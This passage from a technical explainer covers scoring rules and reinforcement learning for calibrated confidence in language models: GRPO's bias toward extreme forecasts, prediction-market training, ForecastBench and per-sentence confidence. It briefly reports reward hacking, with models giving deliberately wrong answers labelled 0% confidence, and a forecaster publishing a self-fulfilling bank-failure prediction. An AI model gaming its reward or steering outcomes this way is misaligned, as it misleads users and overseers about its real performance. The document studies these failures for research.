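right: 2∫₀^q (1 − t) dt = 2q − q²

wrong: −2∫₀^q t dt = −q²

Since 2q − q² equals 1 − (1 − q)², this is correctness minus the Brier score.

The quizzes also show why a model does best by stating its true probability of being right. Suppose that probability is 60% but the model states 80%. It then also answers in the quizzes with thresholds of 65% and 75%, where its expected scores are −0.05 and −0.15. Averaged over ten quizzes and doubled, the loss is 0.04, which is (0.8 − 0.6)². A model that understates its confidence declines to answer in quizzes where its expected score would have been positive. Giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence is equivalent to declining in every quiz, so it scores 0, while an honest attempt with probability p of being right scores p² on average.

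Without the scaling, a right answer earns 1 in every quiz the model enters and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t). The averages are then

right: ∫₀^q 1 dt = q

wrong: −∫₀^q t/(1 − t) dt = q + ln(1 − q)

This is the Brier-log hybrid, which Tan and colleagues found could greatly reduce a model's accuracy. The logarithm comes from the quizzes with thresholds near 100%, which penalise wrong answers most heavily.

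### Choosing which decisions matter

The average doesn't have to count every threshold equally. If w(t) is the weight on threshold t, the reward for a right answer is ∫₀^q (1 − t)w(t) dt and the reward for a wrong one is −∫₀^q t·w(t) dt. A model that reports q when its chance of being right is p gives up

∫ₚ^q (t − p)w(t) dt

This is never negative, and if every threshold has some weight, it is zero only at q = p. The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that, under some technical conditions, every proper score for a yes/no outcome can be built this way, as a weighted average over thresholds, apart from amounts that don't depend on the report. The weight at t is how sharply the graph of the expected score under honest reporting bends there.

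The table shows the weight at four thresholds relative to the weight at 50%.

| Score | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, w = 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log loss, w = 1/(t(1 − t)) | 2.8 | 1 | 2.8 | 25 |
| Brier-log hybrid, w = 1/(1 − t) | 0.6 | 1 | 5 | 50 |

A threshold is the confidence above which a user should act on an answer. If a user gains 1 from acting on a right answer and loses 9 from acting on a wrong one, the threshold is 90%. Raising the model's reported confidence from 60% to 70% wouldn't change this user's decision, but raising it from 85% to 95% would. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, which suits a developer who knows nothing about the users and treats every threshold as equally likely. The hybrid adds weight only to high thresholds, while log loss adds it to low ones too. The zero-one score puts all its weight on a threshold of 50%, and a correctness-only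 reward puts all of it on a threshold of zero, as if every user would act on any answer.

### Stating the threshold in the prompt

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on both the exam rule and its average. They started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a four-billion-parameter model, and used the DAPO-Math-17k collection of mathematics problems.

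In the first version, each prompt stated the exam rule with a threshold t drawn at random between 0 and 1, and GRPO trained the model with the resulting points as the reward. The researchers tracked its performance on the AIME 2024 contest problems over 60 training steps. The model learned to decline more often, but the threshold in the prompt had little effect on its behaviour. Even at t = 0, where declining can never help, it declined so often that its accuracy tended to fall below that of a model trained only for correctness, and at t = 1 it still gave wrong answers.

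Wu and colleagues blame noisy optimisation, and the size of the penalties probably contributed. When thresholds are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the average penalty for a wrong answer is infinite, so a few draws near 1 can outweigh all the others. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation would limit their effect, but in a group where a wrong answer scores −99, a right answer at 1 and a refusal at 0 get nearly the same positive advantage, so training reinforces both. If the model's behaviour doesn't yet depend on the threshold, it may just learn to refuse.

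Other models also follow a stated threshold imperfectly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B gave its own confidence too little weight when deciding whether to answer. A one-percentage-point rise in its confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold.

### Training on the average instead

In the second version, the model wrote a confidence between 0 and 1 after its answer, and the reward was the average over all thresholds. Each response provides more training signal this way, because one confidence determines whether the model would answer or abstain at every threshold, not just at a single stated one. Software can then withhold any answer whose confidence is below the user's chosen threshold.

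With equal weights, this is RLCR's reward. Wu and colleagues also tried a version with log loss's weights, cut off near 0 and 1. This version keeps the reward between −1 and 1 and gives right and wrong answers the same reward at the lowest confidence, so it avoids the loophole in plain log loss.

Most of the runs used PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward a response will get. The critic minimises the squared error between its prediction and the actual reward. When the reward is for correctness, the critic is therefore trained with the Brier score to predict whether the answer is correct, though it doesn't write the answer itself. For this reason, the researchers also tested the critic's final prediction as a measure of confidence.

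The main test was BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The ECE in the table is a smoothed version that doesn't use bins. The fourth column shows the share of answers that are either right and shown or wrong and withheld when the software withholds every answer below 50% confidence. The last column shows how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improves when the model may decline, averaged over all thresholds on a logarithmic scale.

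| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Right decisions at 50% | Gain in right-to-wrong ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 | 33.8% | 0.084 |
| Correctness only | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 | 38.8% | 0.101 |
| Brier reward | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 | 78.2% | 0.802 |
| Log-weighted reward | 36.4% | 0.174 | 0.854 | 77.1% | 1.097 |
| Critic's prediction | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.881 | 79.7% | 1.202 |
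| GPT-5, prompted | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 | 71.8% | 0.207 |

The model trained only for correctness was so overconfident that a user applying a 50% threshold to its stated confidence would have done better to withhold every answer. Withholding everything would have been the right decision 63.9% of the time, compared with 38.8% when using the threshold. For the Brier-trained model, withholding everything would have been right 60.5% of the time, compared with 78.2% when using the threshold.

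The Brier-trained model was also more accurate than the correctness-only model, scoring 75.5% against 70.5% on AIME 2024 and 62.1% against 60.8% on AIME 2025. Its ECE was lower too, at 0.032 against 0.223 on AIME 2024 and 0.077 against 0.301 on AIME 2025. RLCR's reward had lowered accuracy in several of the earlier experiments, but these results show that such a drop isn't inevitable.

Of the two versions that state a confidence, the one trained with the log-weighted reward reduced wrong answers more, and the one trained with the Brier reward had the better AUROC. This fits the log-weighted reward's heavier weight on extreme thresholds, but the difference may come partly from the training algorithm, because the log-weighted model was trained with GRPO, which proved more stable.

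On this test, Wu and colleagues' small model separates its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5 does, a result they stress. But they trained their model on mathematics problems with this reward and only prompted GPT-5 for a confidence. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence of what the training adds than of which model is better at this in general.

They tested this on SimpleQA. The Brier-trained model, whose training used only mathematics problems, answered 5.8% of these factual questions correctly. Its AUROC was 0.704, up from 0.561 for the original model, so some ability to recognise its own errors transferred. Its ECE fell from 0.821 to 0.459, which they describe as on a par with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.451. But Gemini was right about half the time and nearly always certain, while the small model was almost always wrong and probably stated about 50% confidence on average.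 Stating 6% confidence for every answer would have brought the small model's ECE close to zero.

### A number or a refusal

If a model declines to answer whenever its confidence is below 75%, the user can't tell whether it had a good guess at 70% or no idea at all. If the model instead reports its confidence with each answer, the user has that information and can still discard answers below any threshold they choose.

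This matters when the threshold used in training differs from the user's. The invented forecaster is right on 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, so a model like it trained at a threshold of 75% answers the easy questions and declines the hard ones. Someone looking for leads to check might have a threshold of 20%, where a wrong answer loses them only 0.25 points. They miss out on an average of 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.125 points on every hard question the model declines. Someone with a threshold of 95% loses 19 points for a wrong answer, so they lose an average of 1 point on each easy question the model answers, if they act on the answer. The mismatch does no harm on questions where the model's chance of being right is above both thresholds or below both.

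Stating the threshold in the prompt would solve this if models followed it, but Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state one. Without one, the model uses the threshold it acquired in training. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, this threshold was about 39% for Gemma 27B.

Kalai and colleagues argue that withholding a doubtful answer may still be better than labelling it with a low confidence, because some users disregard such warnings. A model that aims for a confidence threshold can also give a less specific answer, which is more useful than declining. If it isn't sure enough of the exact date, it can say "sometime in autumn", whereas "30 September, 5%" tells the user very little.

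A developer can combine abstention thresholds with stated probabilities by training the model to give a probability with each answer, hiding answers below a default threshold, and letting users change the threshold. This works only where the probabilities are calibrated. With Wu and colleagues' Brier-trained model on SimpleQA, hiding answers given a probability below 50% would have been the right choice on 54% of the questions, while hiding every answer would have been right on 94%.

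## Forecasting future events: when the optimiser undoes the incentive

When a model is asked whether it will rain in London on Friday, its answer is a probability, which can be scored against Friday's weather. Brier designed his score for this kind of question. Because the model has no separate answer to give, it can't raise its score by deliberately writing a wrong one, as Tan and colleagues' models did when a proper score was their only reward.

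That protection holds only if the question fixes the possible outcomes in advance. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) has models name an outcome and state how likely it is to be right, so its reward again needs a correctness term. A prompt in *AlphaBet* (2026) avoids the need for that term by listing the options and having the model give a probability for each.

### One outcome per question

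Each question resolves only once, so a good forecast can easily look bad. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 80%. If it happens, their Brier losses are 0.09 and 0.04. If it doesn't, they are 0.49 and 0.64. The overconfident forecaster gets the better score 70% of the time, even though its average loss is higher, at 0.22 against 0.21. The average difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions of this kind.

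The outcomes also arrive late. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live training system that generates about 2,000 questions a day, stores the model's responses and computes the rewards when the events resolve. Most researchers instead use events that have already resolved and show the model only news from before a cutoff date. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, point out that the outcomes then serve as labels, without any human annotation.

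### How GRPO can undo a proper score

When GRPO samples a group of forecasts for a question about a future event, it scores them all against the same outcome. If the event happens, the highest forecast gets the best reward, and if it doesn't, the lowest one does. Training can reach the honest probability only by balancing these upward and downward pushes over many questions, so their relative sizes matter.

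Suppose again that the event has a 70% chance and half the forecasts in a group are ten percentage points higher than the other half. The table shows how far the higher forecast's Brier reward is above or below the group's average. The last column shows the average after GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

| Forecasts in the group | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average | Average after dividing |
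|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.02 | +0.4 |
| 65% and 75% | +0.03 | −0.07 | 0 | +0.4 |
| 85% and 95% | +0.01 | −0.09 | −0.02 | +0.4 |

Without the division, training moves forecasts toward 70% from either side and stops there. With the division, the higher forecast gets +1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't. The average is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 in every row, so training keeps raising the forecast until it reaches 100%.

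The same calculation works for any group of forecasts close to some value q. If the event happens, the Brier reward rises with the forecast at the rate 2(1 − q). If it doesn't, the reward falls at the rate 2q. With p the true probability, the average push is

p · 2(1 − q) − (1 − p) · 2q = 2(p − q)

which is zero at q = p. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of s, their rewards have a standard deviation of about 2(1 − q)s when the event happens and 2qs when it doesn't. Dividing cancels the slopes and leaves

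p/s − (1 − p)/s = (2p − 1)/s

This no longer depends on q. Any event with more than a 50% chance pushes the forecast towards 100%, and any event with less pushes it towards 0%, just as absolute error would. Log loss has the same problem, because its slopes cancel in the same way.

In question answering, one group can contain both right and wrong answers, so the division has a different effect. But if a model gives the same answer in every sample, all its confidences are scored against the same right-or-wrong label, and the same problem could arise.

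### Tests of the mechanism

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derive a more general version. They show that, for large groups, GRPO approximately divides the push from "event happens" by σ₁ and the push from "event doesn't happen" by σ₀, where σ₁ and σ₀ are the average standard deviations of the rewards in each case. When forecasts are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, σ₁ and σ₀ are equal, and the update points in the right direction. As forecasts gather above 50%, σ₀ grows larger than σ₁, which shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. Training will therefore probably improve the forecasts at first and then push them past the true probabilities.

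The first experiment used a toy model with 20 question categories, each with a randomly chosen probability of a "yes". The model picked one of 99 tokens, from 1% to 99%, as its forecast. Trained using GRPO with a log-loss reward, it learned to give 99% to every category with a true probability above one half and 1% to every category below it. The second experiment used Qwen3-4B, trained on results from a real laboratory screen to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a group of other genes in human cells.

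| Algorithm | ECE, toy model | AUROC | ECE, gene screen | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

RLOO compares each reward with the average of the other rewards in the group, and PPO compares it with a learned prediction. Neither divides by the standard deviation. The toy model's forecasts fell on the right side of 50% in 75.1% of cases, whichever algorithm trained it. A forecaster that always says 99% or 1% and is right 75.1% of the time has an ECE of 0.99 − 0.751 = 0.239, the value GRPO produced.

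The remedy is to leave out the division. The average update then has the correct direction, but for a group of G responses its size is (G − 1)/G times the correct one, because each response's own reward is part of the average it is compared with.

Bereket and Leskovec trained only with log loss. They calculated GRPO's bias for the Brier score and found a similar pattern, but didn't train a model with that score. For the gene screen, they evaluated GRPO late in training, after its validation reward had been falling for some time, so stopping earlier would have made GRPO's results look less bad.

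### Training on prediction-market questions

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used the Brier score to train a forecasting model in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They collected 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens, so that the price works as a probability. A typical question asked whether Apple would launch an iPhone SE on 19 February. For each question, they chose a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model was a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen that had already been trained to reason using DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Its reward was minus the Brier score, or −1 if the response contained no valid probability.

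With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. In one response the model wrote that the probability was 1 "unless I'm missing something". Without the division by the standard deviation, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme. Extreme forecasts are right for some questions, so these shares don't measure calibration, but the drift towards 0 and 1 matches the calculation.

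With the division removed, some responses switched between English and Chinese or broke off mid-word. The researchers added penalties for gibberish, unexpected foreign-language text and missing explanations, then trained on the original questions plus 100,000 that a language model had generated from news articles. They also tried ReMax, an algorithm that subtracts a baseline from each reward and doesn't rescale it. The table shows results on 1,265 later Polymarket questions, where a response without a valid forecast counted as 50%.

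| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax closed about two fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. Its advantage over o1, a much larger model, was statistically significant, but the modified GRPO's was not. Some of ReMax's advantage may not come from the training, because combining seven forecasts usually lowers a Brier score by averaging out random variation.

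The researchers also simulated buying one share per question on whichever side the model's forecast implied was underpriced, with a cent added for costs. ReMax's forecasts made $52 on $433 of purchases, compared with $39 for o1. Nearly all of ReMax's profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. So forecasts can be worse than the market's overall and still contain information that its prices lack. But even the untrained model made a profit, which may mean that the recorded prices were easier to beat than real ones would have been.

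### Replacing the single outcome

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, found that training a model on single outcomes failed to teach it to predict the winner of American football games from the state of play. All the plays in a game share one result, so the target is very noisy. The updates also corrupted the model's written reasoning, similar to the garbled text in the Polymarket experiments.

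They replaced the actual result with the share of past games that teams had won from similar situations. If the true chance is 70%, a single result has a variance of 0.21, while the average of 100 independent past results has a variance of 0.0021. The best forecast for a group of similar situations stays the same under squared error. To protect the reasoning, they either had the model give its forecast directly or masked the reasoning tokens so that the reward didn't change them.

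With direct forecasts, a seven-billion-parameter model became as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a larger, leading general-purpose model without special training. On the Brier score, however, it only tied with that larger model and with a simple statistical estimator using a table of game states. The market scored slightly better, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live information that the others lacked. A target built from past win rates limits what a model can learn. For example, if the grouping ignores injuries, the target doesn't change when a team loses its quarterback.

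Market prices could also serve as training targets. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the choice between outcomes and prices as a tradeoff between variance and bias. A price doesn't depend on how one event happened to turn out, but a model trained to match it also learns the market's mistakes. The profits on evenly priced Polymarket questions suggest that a model trained on outcomes can learn information the price doesn't reflect.

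### Five proper scores, one optimiser

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of proper score matters once the optimiser no longer divides by the standard deviation. They also removed the usual penalty for moving away from the original model (the KL penalty), because it makes the best forecast a compromise between the honest probability and the original model's forecast. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, on 7,076 questions from news events and tested it on 965 others.

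Two of the five scores come from the beta family, which sets how much weight each decision threshold gets. Beta(2,8) gives the most weight to a threshold of 12.5%. Beta(8,8) gives the most weight to 50%, and less than a thousandth as much to 10%.

| Reward | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.559 | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log loss | −0.513 | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
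| Brier | −0.519 | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | −0.527 | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.522 | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.554 | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

All five rewards helped, and Beta(8,8) helped least. This makes sense because Beta(8,8) hardly penalises errors in low forecasts, and many honest forecasts must have been low, since only 27% of the training events happened. The differences among the other four rewards are small, and most results come from a single training run per reward. When the researchers repeated the log-loss and Brier runs, small differences in overall performance changed from run to run.

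A more stable difference appeared when a statistical model separated bias (forecasts that are too high or too low on average), information and random noise. The Brier-trained model's forecasts contained more information about the outcomes, and the log-trained model's forecasts were less noisy. Averaging several forecasts reduces noise, so a user who can do that may prefer the Brier-trained model, while someone acting on a single forecast may prefer the log-trained one.

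### Reading a Brier score

Always saying 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25 on any set of yes/no questions, but a lower score often isn't evidence of skill. In the last experiment, 28.5% of the test events happened, so a forecaster who gave every question the training average of 27% would have scored about 0.204. The untrained model scored 0.186, which is only slightly better.

Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a published training recipe, reports two baselines alongside its results. Its reward is 1 minus the Brier score, so always answering 50% gets a reward of 0.750, while always answering with the training average gets 0.771. Qwen3.8-27B's reward rose from 0.800 before training to 0.829 after 128 steps, but it fell from 0.826 at step 64 to 0.807 at step 96, a drop about two thirds as large as the overall gain. With 256 test questions, a difference of that size between two models is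 weak evidence that one forecasts better.

Brier scores on different sets of questions are not comparable. A perfectly calibrated forecaster can't average better than 0.25 on fair coin flips. On events that happen 5% of the time, someone who knows only that rate and always says 5% scores 0.0475. These two values are the uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition, which can easily be larger than any difference in skill. The Polymarket price scored 0.151 on the 1,265 questions above, but a system that scores 0.06 on some other set may well be a worse forecaster.

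### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Half of each overall score comes from "market" questions, taken from forecasting platforms, and half from "dataset" questions, generated from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. The benchmark adjusts scores for question difficulty, since forecasters answer different sets, and converts them to a Brier Index from 0% to 100%. The published figures fit the formula 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so always saying 50% gives an index of 50%.

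According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, superforecasters had an index score of 80.3 on market questions in April 2026, while the best AI system had 75.8. These scores correspond to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059, so the AI system's loss was about 50% higher. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the comparison, but the index figures come from the public leaderboard.

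By July the lead had largely disappeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, the first AI system to do so. Overall, the differences between the superforecasters and the systems from Cassi (p = 0.41), xAI and Google DeepMind were not statistically significant, though this doesn't prove that they forecast equally well. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

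Market questions have another complication, because entrants can see the market price. Good Judgment cites the benchmark team's finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared all 527 forecasters on the leaderboard on 11 August with the prices they had received. After allowing for the number of comparisons, none had beaten the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, so an entrant could have roughly matched them on these questions by copying the price.

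The gap is also narrow on the forecasting platform Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935).

Cassi's system searches for news, combines several models and has another model review their reasoning. Any of those steps could explain its rank, so we can't tell from this how much training with proper scores contributed.

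### When the answers leak

Testing a model on past events is informative only if the model has no access to the outcomes. Its training text may include reports of an outcome, or a search engine may return a misdated article that reveals it. If outcomes leak this way during training, a proper score rewards near-certain forecasts for those events, and the model may carry that confidence over to events whose outcomes it hasn't seen.

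The selection of questions can also reveal the answer. Suppose a researcher collects questions in March and keeps only the resolved ones. A question about whether something will happen before June can have resolved by then only if the thing happened, so the answer is always yes. Turtel and colleagues therefore tested only on questions that were due to close before the dataset was built in their Polymarket experiments. They placed every test forecast after the last training question had resolved, and used OpenAI's o3 to look for articles that contained later information. They also trained on each question only once, in date order, because a second pass let the model learn the outcomes themselves.

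Thinking Machines also separates training and test events by date, but notes that Qwen3.8's reported knowledge cutoff of early 2025 is unconfirmed. ForecastBench avoids the problem by collecting forecasts before the events resolve.

### Forecasts that influence the event

Suppose a widely trusted model publishes the chance that a bank will fail. If the forecast is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 10% chance of failing. If it is 50% or higher, they withdraw their money and the bank has a 98% chance of failing. Only forecasts of 10% and 98% are accurate once published. The expected Brier loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the first and 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 0.02 for the second. A model that minimises expected Brier loss will therefore publish 98%, which makes the bank much more likely to fail.

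A proper score can also favour an inaccurate forecast over an accurate one. Suppose the chance of failure is 20% plus 0.6 times the forecast. The only accurate forecast is 50%, since 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, but its expected Brier loss of 0.25 is the highest of any possible forecast. A forecast of 0% leads to a 20% chance of failure and a forecast of 100% leads to an 80% chance, and both have an expected loss of 0.20.

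Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study this problem in general in *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules*. They call a forecast a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes after it is published, and they show that the report with the best expected score usually isn't one. For yes/no events, they prove that if the forecast's influence is limited, a proper score can be chosen to bring the best report as close as desired to a fixed point. With three or more outcomes, this is impossible in general.

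One way to do this for yes/no events is to make the weight on each decision threshold t grow as e^(kt). In the second bank example, the best report under such a score is 0.5 + 1.5/k. With k = 30 this is 55%, and the resulting chance of failure is 53%. But this weighting makes the score very uneven. Each rise of ten percentage points in the threshold multiplies the weight by about 20, so errors in low forecasts are barely penalised compared with errors in high ones. Even a perfect version of this score wouldn't save the bank in the first example, because 98% is a fixed point too.

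Training may not follow the incentive. Most of the models above learned from events that had already resolved, which no forecast could influence. If a model instead trained on live events and GRPO scored a whole group of forecasts against one outcome, every forecast in the group would share the benefit of a more predictable event, and subtracting the group's average would remove that benefit. The push would again be proportional to the actual probability minus the forecast, provided the training didn't divide by the standard deviation and no single forecast in the group determined the outcome. Training would then settle at 50% in the second example, and at 10% or 98% in the first, depending on which side of 50% the model's forecasts started.

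## Long answers with many claims: what counts as the outcome

A yes/no forecast comes with an obvious outcome to score, but a paragraph doesn't. Suppose a model writes a short biography of the mathematician Ada Lovelace that makes five claims:

1. She was born in London in 1815.
2. Her father was the poet Lord Byron.
3. She translated an article about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer.
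4. Her notes on the article explained how the machine could calculate Bernoulli numbers.
5. She died in Paris in 1852.

The first four claims are true, but the place of death is wrong, because she died in London. If the model writes "90%" under the paragraph, nobody can score that figure without first deciding which event it refers to. The last column of the table below assumes that each claim has a 90% chance of being true and that errors are independent.

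| Event | Outcome | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| All five claims are true | No | 59% |
| At least three claims are true | Yes | 99% |
| One particular claim is true | Yes for 1–4, no for 5 | 90% |

The 59% is 0.9 to the fifth power, which assumes the five claims are independent, but claims in one text rarely are. A model that confuses Lovelace with someone else will get several claims wrong at once, and it writes later sentences to fit earlier ones. If each claim is true 90% of the time, the chance that the whole paragraph is true can be anywhere from 50%, if no two errors ever occur together, to 90%, if all five claims are always wrong together.

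A paragraph can be misleading even if all its claims pass a fact check. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that mixes up two people named Dick Hanley, one from American football and the other from swimming. The metric FActScore splits a text into short facts and reports the share that a source supports. The paragraph scores 100% because Wikipedia supports each fact separately. The share also depends on how the text is split. If Lovelace's birthplace and birth year count as two claims instead of one, her biography is 83% true instead of 80%.

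### One confidence per sentence

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained models to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after every sentence, so that each figure has its own outcome. A grader compares each sentence with retrieved evidence and rates its accuracy from 0 to 10. With the grade f and the confidence c both divided by ten, the reward rises with the average over all sentences of

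f ln c + (1 − f) ln(1 − c)

For a sentence that is entirely right or entirely wrong, this is minus the log loss.

The training topics came from WildHallucinations, a collection of 7,919 people, places and other things that users had asked chatbots about. One version of the method used GRPO, with a frozen copy of the model as the grader because calling GPT-4o throughout training would have cost too much. Another used DPO on pairs of responses with identical sentences but different confidences. The preferred response had GPT-4o's ratings as its confidences, and the other had random numbers. GPT-4o also graded the tests.

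The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on held-out WildHallucinations topics and on Bios, a set of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. The trained models rated sentences that the original model had written. LUQ, the strongest earlier method, measures how well a sentence agrees with other responses sampled from the model. The rank correlation is 1 if the confidences put the sentences in the same order as the grades and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

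| Method | Brier, WildHallucinations | ECE | Rank correlation | Brier, Bios | ECE | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.108 | 0.060 | 0.09 | 0.209 | 0.241 | 0.01 |
| LUQ | 0.145 | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.200 | 0.295 | 0.64 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.091 | 0.152 | 0.51 | 0.166 | 0.258 | 0.56 |
| GRPO | 0.057 | 0.025 | 0.57 | 0.085 | 0.042 | 0.65 |
| DPO | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.60 | 0.090 | 0.073 | 0.66 |

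LUQ ranked the sentences almost as well as the trained models did, so the trained models' advantage is mostly in the overall level of their confidences. A simple remapping of LUQ's scores might have corrected its confidence level too. But LUQ needs many samples per question, and Zhang and colleagues' method was about 20 times faster.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy GPT-4o's ratings, left the model badly overconfident. One reason may be that the software always picked the most probable rating. If similar sentences get a 10 six times out of ten and a 0 otherwise, the most probable rating is 10, although the average is 6. This can't be the whole explanation, because DPO with random alternatives also favours the most common rating but did much better.

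After training with GRPO, ECE on WildHallucinations was 0.025 with the log reward, 0.087 with the squared-error reward and 0.108 with the absolute-error reward. Zhang and colleagues credit the log reward's success partly to its being a proper score. Squared error is also proper, so the gap between the two must have another cause, perhaps the log reward's heavier penalty for confident mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which had driven forecasts of single events to 0% and 100%. That problem is less likely here because each response in a group makes several claims of its own, so the responses don't all share one outcome.

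On short trivia questions, the GRPO model had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.86 for Rewarding Doubt, which trained on that dataset and used about thirty times as many examples.

Scoring sentences separately doesn't penalise contradictions between them. In one example, the DPO model described *Daubert*, a US Supreme Court case about scientific testimony. It gave a probability of 80% to the false claim that responsibility for evaluating such evidence had passed to a panel of court-appointed scientists. Three sentences later, it gave 100% to the correct claim that the trial judge is the gatekeeper.

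The earlier confidences seem to help with later ones. When Zhang and colleagues hid them, the GRPO model's rank correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.43. We would expect this if errors in a text tend to occur together, but the model had always seen the earlier figures in training, so the unfamiliar format may also have contributed to the drop.

Some texts have no grades for individual claims. In a mathematical solution, for example, a wrong final answer doesn't reveal where the error occurred. Wu and colleagues trained confidences for the individual steps using only the grade of the final answer. They note that it is unclear what "correct" means for some steps, such as one that rightly points out an error in an earlier step.

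### Scoring what a reader can predict

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) scores a forecast that someone makes after reading the text. A language model turns a trivia question with a known answer into a request for a paragraph on the topic, and the model being trained writes that paragraph. A reader uses the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability on the true one. If the paragraph leads the reader to put 90% on the band Alt-J and 5% on Blur, the reward is −0.11 when Alt-J is right and −3.0 when Blur is right.

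This reward restores the assumption that a forecaster can't influence the outcome, because the model doesn't choose the answer to the trivia question. Deliberately writing something false and labelling it doubtful doesn't raise the reward, because the reader still has to find the true answer. A proper score therefore encourages both accuracy and honest confidence without a separate bonus for correctness. Adding irrelevant true statements doesn't raise the reward either. But each paragraph is scored on only one question, so a false aside isn't penalized unless it misleads the reader about that question.

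Band and colleagues trained the model in two stages. First, they sampled several paragraphs per topic from Llama 2 7B and had Claude 2 merge them into one summary, with confidence statements that reflected how often each claim appeared. Fine-tuning on these summaries taught the model to write phrases such as "I estimate with 75% confidence". In the second stage, they used PPO to train the model on the reader's reward.

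Human readers would have been too slow for the second stage, so Band and colleagues replaced them with two small networks. One extracted the possible answers from the paragraph, and the other gave each answer a probability. Because the second network rated each answer separately, the probabilities didn't have to add up to 1, and a paragraph could have received a high reward by making every answer look likely. To prevent this, Band and colleagues subtracted a penalty of λ|1 − Z| from the reward, where Z is the sum of the probabilities. Inflating the sum to Z raises the log reward by at most ln Z, which is less than Z − 1, so for any λ above 1 the penalty is larger than the gain and the score stays strictly proper.

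The table compares three versions of Llama 2 7B. "Factuality training" means reinforcement learning that rewarded paragraphs for containing the right answer. SciQ contains science exam questions and BioASQ contains biomedical ones. Accuracy is the share of questions where the reader's most probable answer was right or, for biographies, the share of claims that were true.

| Test | Factuality training: accuracy | ECE | Summaries only: accuracy | ECE | Reader's reward: accuracy | ECE |
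|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, simulated readers | 63.3% | 0.367 | 61.0% | 0.166 | 64.7% | 0.108 |
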